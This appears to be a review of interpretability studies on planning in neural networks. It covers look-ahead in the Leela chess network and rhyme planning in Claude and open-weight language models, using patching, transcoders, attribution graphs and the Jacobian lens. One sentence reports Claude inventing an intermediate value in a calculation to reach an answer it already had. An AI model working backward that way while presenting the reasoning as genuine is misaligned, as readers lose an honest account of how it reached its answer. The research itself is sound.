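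None of this shows that Leela compares different lines. To test whether it does, Cruz collected 609 positions with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Each first move had its own follow-up, and all four moves landed on different squares. Patching the landing square of one first move's follow-up often made Leela more likely to choose the other first move.

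This is good evidence that the network represents two continuations of the same position and that each supports its own first move. The evidence that it compares them is weaker. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability, even if the network evaluates the two lines separately. The comparison may happen only in the last step, when the network turns scores into probabilities. The Sokoban network, by contrast, has kernels through which one route suppresses another, and when the researchers cut those kernels, both routes remained.

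### Following a single move through the layers

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow a whole decision through BT4, a newer and stronger Leela transformer. They used transcoders to imitate its MLPs and a similar auxiliary network to imitate its attention layers. The auxiliary network has many simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. The units of both are features, and many have a meaning that a chess player can recognise. One feature, for example, marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture, and it was right in 97% of the cases the team checked.

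Three chess players rated the consistency of the features from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind they were rating. Transcoder features scored 4.15, attention features 3.73, and the network's own MLP units 2.05.

Lin and colleagues trace a move by removing each active feature in turn and measuring the change in the move's probability. They keep the features with the largest effects, measure how strongly each one influences those in later layers, and draw the result as a graph. The method covers attention and MLPs in all layers, whereas patching a square shows only that something important is stored there.

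In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. The graph leads to three kinds of information that affect the mating move:

- Attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry information from White's bishop on d3 to h7, the square where the bishop protects the queen. Cutting the connections from d3 to h7 in these features lowered the probability of the mate only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Pushing the activations strongly against the features lowered it to 0.7%.
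- Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends along its row. It is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, and not on h7 behind it. When the team copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%.
- The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, but it keeps Leela from choosing it. Without that pawn on the board, the mating move rises to 91.7%. Removing just the feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect, raising it to 90.6%.

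In the third result, Lin and colleagues trace a mistake to one feature on one square, but their explanation of how the feature causes it is incomplete. They argue that the pawn makes the white queen on h3 look protected, which makes the network less likely to move it. Manipulating the later feature that reflects this protection raised the mating move by only 3.62 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62, so most of the pawn feature's effect must occur some other way.

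The graphs are also consistent with Leela evaluating candidate moves largely in parallel and comparing them at the end. For each position, the team took the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. The overlap was 1.6% where Leela clearly preferred one move and 13.7% where both moves started from the same square. Features also affected others in their own set much more than features in the other set. The output stage encourages parallel evaluation because it scores each move from its start and end squares.

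The main example requires looking at most one move ahead. Lin and colleagues report that in another position their graph also recovers the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found, with a more complete chain of steps.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

BT4's missed mate raises the question of how often the network plays the wrong move despite a correct internal computation. Jenner and colleagues could not answer this because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, examines the failures of the same network, which they say has about 95 million parameters.

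A version of the logit lens reads out move probabilities after a chosen layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, while keeping the rescaling steps that Leela applies to its residual stream. Always playing the readout's top move gave an Elo rating of 351 for the input alone, 993 for layer 5, 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The big gains come after layer 11, about where information moves from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move.

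One solved puzzle shows how the choice develops across layers. Black wins by putting a knight on g3 with check. White's h-pawn takes it, and Black mates by moving a rook to h6 on the open file. The readout favours queen moves at the input and captures in the early layers. At layers 9 and 10 it favours a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12 its top choice is the rook move to h6, one move too early. The final output gives the knight sacrifice a probability of 87.6%.

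In other puzzles, the right move ranks first in some middle layer and then drops to a lower rank. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the preceding moves had been played, so Leela can finish the line if someone else plays the first move.

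In one of these puzzles, Black wins by giving up a rook for a pawn on g4. This move ranks first from layer 4 to layer 13, peaks at 88% at layer 10, and ends at 12%. The final output ranks two other rook moves higher, which keep the material but no longer win.

The whole set looks similar. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, 76.9% begin with a check and 77.9% begin with a capture. In 68.3% of cases, Leela plays a quiet move instead. The puzzles end in checkmate 45.6% of the time, and about half of those mates take only two moves.

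Leela's value output, its estimate of who will win, misses the win in the puzzle position, as does its choice of move. On average, the value output gives 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move is played, the estimate for a win rises to 75.6%. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the position after the right move with the position after Leela's choice, the value output rated the first higher in 97.0% of puzzles, but both of those positions come one half-move after the puzzle position.

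### Whether look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles

A middle layer could rank the right move first by luck. In a puzzle where the solution is a queen sacrifice on b1, the readout gives that move a probability of 62.9% after layer 0. At this depth, Leela tends to favor any capture, so look-ahead is very unlikely to be the reason.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up's square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single connection in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe found the follow-up's square in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Based on the effect of patching the follow-up's square, they counted 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test as showing look-ahead.

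They also tested whether look-ahead had produced the solutions that the network lost. They used 2,068 puzzles in which the patching test had shown look-ahead and the right move still came first at layer 13. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for cutting the head's other connections. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum figures because information can take other routes, but they don't show how many of the lost solutions came from look-ahead and how many from simpler preferences for checks and captures.

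In most of the forgotten puzzles, the right move loses first place in the last layer, layer 14. It ranks first in 43.7% of these puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the attention part of layer 14. The final MLP then displaces it wherever it still ranks first, since Leela by definition gets every forgotten puzzle wrong.

Removing that MLP would not repair the network, because the last layer usually improves the choice of move. The layer 13 readout plays about 600 Elo points below the full network and gets the first move right in only 76.7% of the puzzles that Leela solves. The last layer makes the network stronger overall, even though it also causes the forgotten puzzles.

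### A learned preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers prefer moves that carry little risk on the board. To measure this, they used the formulas with which an old version of Stockfish scores features of a position such as king safety, as earlier studies of AlphaZero's concepts had done. For a formula $c$ and a position $s$, they computed

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m)-c(s)],$$

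where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$'s readout gives to move $m$ and $s_m$ is the position after it. The result is the average change in, say, king safety if the layer chose the move. In 10,000 positions from ordinary games between engines, early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the enemy king. Late layers increasingly favoured protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

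They then steered the activations so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the direction from ordinary games and set the strength using a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles. Steering at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the separate collection, it raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random directions did much worse. At the chosen strength, Leela solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

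But the steering could work simply by making Leela play more aggressively. Puzzles reward sacrifices and checks, so this should help whether or not it uncovers a solution that the network had already found. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which removing an override can't explain.

Two further results support the original explanation. First, Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each formula distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Formulas that did this well were moderately better for steering, but three of the four safety formulas worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. Second, when the team steered at layer 2, about three quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles appeared only in the last layer, so the steering mostly weakened the override and did little to strengthen the solution in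 the layers before it.

The training objective does not cause this error. Leela learns from the visit counts of a tree search, as AlphaGo Zero did. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught Leela the right move. A general preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

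Search also corrects most of these errors when Leela plays as a full engine, but a model that acts on its first answer has no such correction. Leela finds the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions and in 99.1% with a budget of 2,048.

Finding a working look-ahead mechanism in Leela is not enough to predict which move it will play, because other parts of the network can override the mechanism. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network lacks the means to find the right one.

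### Look-ahead or a large store of patterns

The puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used are a narrow sample of chess positions, and the forgotten puzzles add only failures on similar tactics. Nobody has shown that the mechanism matters in quiet positions. The jump in playing strength after layer 11 suggests it might, since the jump appears in whole games, but other improvements in those layers could explain it.

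A more basic objection is that Leela may recognise tactics without working them out. Experienced players know the theme of giving up a piece to open a line for a rook, and a network could store thousands of such themes, each with its follow-up. Choosing the puzzles with a weaker network does not rule this out, because that network has only 390,000 parameters and can store far fewer patterns. Patching h4 does not rule it out either, since a pattern detector would also need to check whether the rook can safely go there. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

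The results on the piece-movement heads are harder to explain as recall. A stored theme would not obviously require information to move along a rook's lines from a square the rook has not yet reached. L12H12 also plays a similar role at different depths, which suggests a reusable computation. However, the dependence on checkmate and particular patterns of captures looks more like a set of specialised tricks than a general method. Leela most likely recognises a promising type of tactic and then uses shared machinery to check a few half-moves of it.

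Settling this would require explaining how information about the follow-up move gets onto its square. The experiments trace that information from about layer 10 onward, once it is there, but not the steps that pick the rook move to h4 out of all the moves White might make later. Those steps are hard to recover because an extra component in Leela adjusts every head's attention weights according to the whole board, so researchers cannot work out the weights from the contents of two squares alone.

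## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line limits what the last word of the second can be, long before the model writes it, and the words in between have to lead up to it. This makes a couplet closer to a chess puzzle than ordinary text is. In a puzzle, the best line is on record, so researchers know which later move to look for inside the network. In ordinary text, many different words could come next, and a trace of a later word in a model's activations may only reflect the topic.

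A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then looking for a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could pick the last word before starting the line and write towards it. Both methods can produce the same poem, so the text doesn't reveal which one the model used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find improvisation when they examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

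### A more readable copy of the model

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). An MLP's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in several unrelated computations. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

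A transcoder, the kind of auxiliary network that Lin and colleagues used on Leela, imitates an MLP using more readable units called features. It is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, with a penalty that keeps almost all of its features at zero for any given token. In a language model, a feature often represents a word, a sound or a topic, and researchers label it by reading the text that activates it.

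Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k.$$

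JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ so that $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the real MLP's output with few features active. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. On a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and, to keep easy cases from raising the score, prompts where it predicted the next token with at least 80% confidence.

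A 50% match is too low to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues tailor the replacement model to each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's at every token and layer. They then use both as constants in the replacement model. The replacement model then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but these constants guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way inside.

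### Drawing and testing a graph

With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of the routes between them. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the possible next tokens.

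Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. Some of the computation also skips the Texas features.

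The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues test it by changing activations in Claude itself. They group and label the features before measuring the results, and they suppress a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude answered with other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

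The graph and the experiment agree partly automatically, because the intervention holds activations at forced values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what Claude writes.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. In a poem, it could show that information from the line break affects the last word, but not why a head attends to the line break at that point. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem with a prompt about the opposite of "small", where a crucial step seems to work by changing where heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns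 to the graphs.

The recorded errors appear in the graph as unlabeled nodes with no incoming arrows, so any step the transcoder fails to capture looks like an input with no cause.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, because the attention weights and errors change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the transcoder's weights directly to find mechanisms that hold across prompts. This worked for adding small numbers, but the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs.

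Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including the couplet, come from that quarter.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

The prompt was for a rhyming couplet and included the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

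Lindsey and colleagues first drew the graph for the word "rabbit". If Claude had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have come together at the end of the line. Instead, an important group of features was active on the newline token between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second. The graph shows these steps:

1. Features on the token "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words with a matching sound.
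2. The sound features activate features for possible last words, among them "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Six words later, just before the end of the second line, these word features contribute to features that make Claude write "rabbit".

Other features in the full circuit favour words containing an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

The team then suppressed the features for the rhyme and the planned words at the line break, or added features for other sounds and words. Both changes strongly affected the probability of the last word.

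The researchers also tested whether it mattered where they intervened. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, which they had found in another poem and which responds to that word in many contexts. They tried this at one token after another, and it changed the last word of the line only when applied at the line break. If the feature simply pushed Claude to say "green" wherever it was active, the intervention should also have worked just before the end of the line.

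### Writing towards the rhyme

So far the results show only that Claude stores a word and uses it later. Hanna and Ameisen's second condition for planning requires the stored word to shape the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by drawing another graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to "like" through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

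The team repeated the interventions at the line break and let Claude write the second line from the beginning, taking 500 samples for each experiment. Claude restructured the whole line so that it led naturally to the new last word.

To test this beyond one couplet, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of these poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Claude would normally follow with "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was.

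Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme it would normally serve. The "rabbit" feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word, since one line that Lindsey and colleagues list as a success ends in "a timid hare".

The 70% figure measures how well Claude writes towards a word that researchers supply. It is less clear how often Claude chooses such a word itself, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no features for the words Claude planned.

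### How much the couplet shows

Two of the four questions about planning have good answers in the case of the couplet. Claude represents the last word of the line before it starts writing the line, and both that word and the words leading up to it depend on the representation.

There is strong evidence that Claude plans its rhymes, but only weak evidence that it searches by comparing alternatives. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, and suppressing one leads Claude to use the other. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model considers several possibilities, but they did not isolate a step that decides between them, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues did isolate one in the Sokoban network. Claude may end on "rabbit" only because the word "carrot" in the first line makes it more active, which would not require judging which word leads to the better line.

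The explanation also covers only some poems. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but not how common it is. They found a second example of working backward in a calculation, where Claude made up an intermediate value that would lead to a target answer it already had. This suggests that working backward from a goal is not confined to rhyme.

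### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs are slow to use because training a transcoder takes considerable effort, and even an experienced reader needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, to find a planned rhyme in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

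Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens first translates a middle layer's activations into the final layer's format. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, and here each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream when one number at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute the table for the effect of each token $t$ on itself and on every later token $t'$, then average over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

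$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this table and apply the model's normal output stage:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token a score, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens uses the same formula without $J_\ell$.

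Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to say a word from how the model uses that word in one context. Including later tokens matters for a rhyme because the token right after a line break starts the new line, and the rhyme comes at the end of that line.

The matrix product $W_U J_\ell$ also gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary, so researchers can use the lens to change activations as well as read them. To swap word $s$ for word $t$, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, measure how much of each is present, $c=V^\dagger h$, and exchange the two amounts:

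$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

$V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the best-fitting amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. A hypothetical activation with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would end up with 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light", and everything else in it would stay the same.

### "Fight" becomes "light"

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned rhyme therefore affected a word before it, as "rabbit" had in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

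Without the swap, the topic could explain why "fight" appeared in the lens, since a marching soldier suggests a fight even without a rhyme. But the topic would not explain why replacing "fight" with another rhyme for "night" changes both the ending and the word before it.

This experiment is less precise than the Haiku one about where the plan is stored. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token, so it could have taken effect just before "coming" instead of at the line break. The couplet is also a single example. The 70% success rate they report for such swaps in Sonnet 4.5 comes from 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, not from poems.

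Researchers used a set of poems to compare the Jacobian lens with other lenses for reading activations. The Jacobian lens recovered the expected hidden words much more reliably than the logit lens. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, recovered almost none of them, and in one poem it gave only blank space at the line break. A method that predicts the next token will usually miss a plan for a later one.

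Another experiment suggests that the directions found by the lens also matter for longer poems. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5, sparing those for words the model was already likely to say next. The model then wrote sonnets that scored well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but its ability to classify sentiment or find an answer in a passage hardly changed. A sonnet needs much more than rhymes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of losing rhyme planning.

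### What the lens adds and what it misses

The lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer and needs no auxiliary network, so researchers can apply it to many more texts than they could cover with graphs. But it explains less than a graph does. It shows "fight" at the start of the line, but not how "night" led to it or which competing rhymes were not chosen. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not worked out how a word becomes readable with the lens.

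The basic lens has directions only for single-token words, so a planned rhyme of several tokens might appear only as a fragment, or not at all. Its ranked list also does not show how the words relate to one another, so it cannot distinguish "fight" as the planned ending from "fight" as the subject of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with a tool from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns activations into written descriptions. They gave an AI investigator running on Claude Opus 4.6 one tool at a time and asked it to judge four claims about planning in a couplet that Opus 4.6 had written. The investigator did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoders. The answers counted as correct came from the autoencoder study, so the result shows that the tools agree but not that either is right.

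That test reused the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit word for word. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have memorized it. A model reciting a line from memory could also represent the line's last word early, without working out a rhyme.

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. But the library released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) generates attribution graphs for open-weight models, and researchers have since tried the rhyme test on several of them.

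## The rhyme test on open-weight models of different sizes

In 2026 three studies looked in open-weight models for the kind of rhyme planning seen in Claude, and their results seem to conflict. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the Plan?*, report planning in all 23 of their models, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found almost no planning in the couplets of a 14-billion-parameter model. Ma and Rui found that the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its planned word, affects the rhyme in only one of 14 models.

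The models come from Alibaba (Qwen3), Google (Gemma 2 and Gemma 3) and Meta (Llama 3). The number before the "B" in a name such as Qwen3-14B is the parameter count in billions. Differences in what each team counted as planning and which activations it changed explain most of the conflict between their findings.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen started with a test easier than a couplet, based on the accountant example from their definition of planning. They gave each Qwen3 model 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", each preceded by a completed example, and the model had to choose between "a" and "an". Of the nouns described, 105 need "an".

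Every model got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did so by always writing "a". Accuracy on "an" rose gradually with model size and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, even the smallest models often produced the expected noun. In a companion test, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Small models did the subtraction correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog", producing the verb without using the number they were about to write.

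Attribution graphs show how the larger models avoid this. On the last word of the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are already active. They activate features that make the model output "a" or "an", and those raise the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen call the "accountant" features planning features. When they set these features to zero in cases where the model had chosen correctly, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where it had chosen wrongly, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was right, presumably because a model that writes "a" by default doesn't need a plan to do so. Boosting random features did not help.

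The "accountant" features promote "an" mainly through the article features, rather than directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the "accountant" features again while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct push. The effect was much weaker, and it hurt as often as it helped. This meets their second condition for planning, that the model works back from the goal to an earlier word. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, but they reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the larger models plan too.

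The same features suggest why only Qwen3-14B was reliable. When the 4B and 8B models failed on an "an" noun, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases, and the smallest models hardly ever had any. Boosting the features corrects the answer in the mid-sized models, so those models must already have the connections from the plan to the article, but the plan doesn't switch on every time.

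The threshold also depends on the task. Qwen3-8B already got every dog example right. On a Spanish version, where the model has to choose "el" or "la" to match the noun that follows, no model got "la" right more than 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word before its noun, much as English needs "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. They conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with the tasks that are common in training and matter most for prediction.

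### Couplets in Qwen3

For the rhyme test, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, to avoid famous couplets that a model might have memorised. Qwen3-14B completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The graph for "laid" shows how it got there:

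1. At the end of the first line, some features represent the sound of "stayed" and others mark the end of a line of verse.
2. The model writes most of the second line with little influence from the sound.
3. About halfway through, features for "near the end of a line" become active. They cause attention heads to look back to the end of the first line and copy the sound features from there.
4. The copied features stay active until the model writes a word that rhymes.

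This is close to the improvisation that Anthropic's researchers expected to find in Claude but did not. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "near the end" features early in the line, the larger models produced a rhyme more than two words too early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The test for planning was to weaken the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthen those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair result given that they find the original rhyme only about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would cause.

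But the new words did not lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from the original second line and from the altered one, then let the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. If the model had planned the altered line around the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the altered line.

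They did see signs of planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features while a model was continuing a children's story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of these continuations contained the intended word, made sense and had suitable words leading up to it, but the share grew with model size.

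### The rhyme word and the line break

Ma and Rui asked whether a model keeps the information about its coming rhyme at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui also measured how much better a probe did there than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, no model with up to 8 billion parameters had a clear advantage.

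Ma and Rui used patching to test whether a model uses this information. They ran the model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". A successful patch made the model write "and hoped that someone would appear". This table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
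|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break. Patching its layers one at a time showed that the rhyme word mattered in the early layers and lost its influence around layer 30. The line break then became the main influence, peaking at 63% at layer 33.

A few attention heads carry the rhyme information to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word, and the top three attend to almost nothing else. Replacing the outputs of just those three had almost no effect, but replacing the outputs of five heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. Path patching, which lets through only what these heads pick up from the rhyme word, raised this to 57%, about nine tenths of the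 effect of replacing everything at the line break. Replacing the outputs of five random heads or of the MLPs had no effect.

The mechanism is clear, but Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. In the prompts they list, the second line has already begun ("and hoped that"), so the experiment tests where the rhyme comes from but cannot show whether the model shapes a whole line around it.

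Maar and colleagues steered instead of patching, and tested more models. They took ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each group. To steer a model from one group to another, they added 1.5 times the difference between the two groups' average activations, at one layer and one token. They kept the layer and token that worked best for each model.

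Steering at the rhyme word worked in all 23 models. Except in the models that rhymed worst, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one did without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The results of the two studies therefore agree for every model that both tested. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B, which uses the line break even though the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference, and neither team knows what does. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and to the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not to the one after the second, where there is nothing left to plan. The corresponding feature in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't respond to line breaks.

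Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend completely on the line break. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later words from attending to either the line break or the rhyme word, but blocking both ruined the rhyme. So although patching showed which of the two the model normally relies on in its later layers, it can rhyme using either one.

### Does the second line lead up to the rhyme?

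An improvising model would look up the sound stored on the rhyme word when it reached the end of the second line, so altering that sound would change its rhyme too. Steering at the rhyme word therefore works on both planners and improvisers. Ma and Rui treat a model that depends on the rhyme word throughout as lacking a planning site at the line break, whereas Maar and colleagues count the same dependence as forward planning. The two studies use different terms here, but their data don't conflict.

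A model that plans its rhyme, rather than improvising it, should choose the words in the middle of the line to lead to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested this by regeneration. A model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to complete the remaining text. If it had written the line to lead to an "-ick" word, the remaining words should make such a word more likely, even though there is no longer a line to rhyme with.

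In all the models, the regenerated word came from the original rhyme group more often than expected by chance. Steered lines predicted the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines predicted the original one. Gemma-2-9B, for example, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". From these results, Maar and colleagues conclude that planning starts at 1 billion parameters or below.

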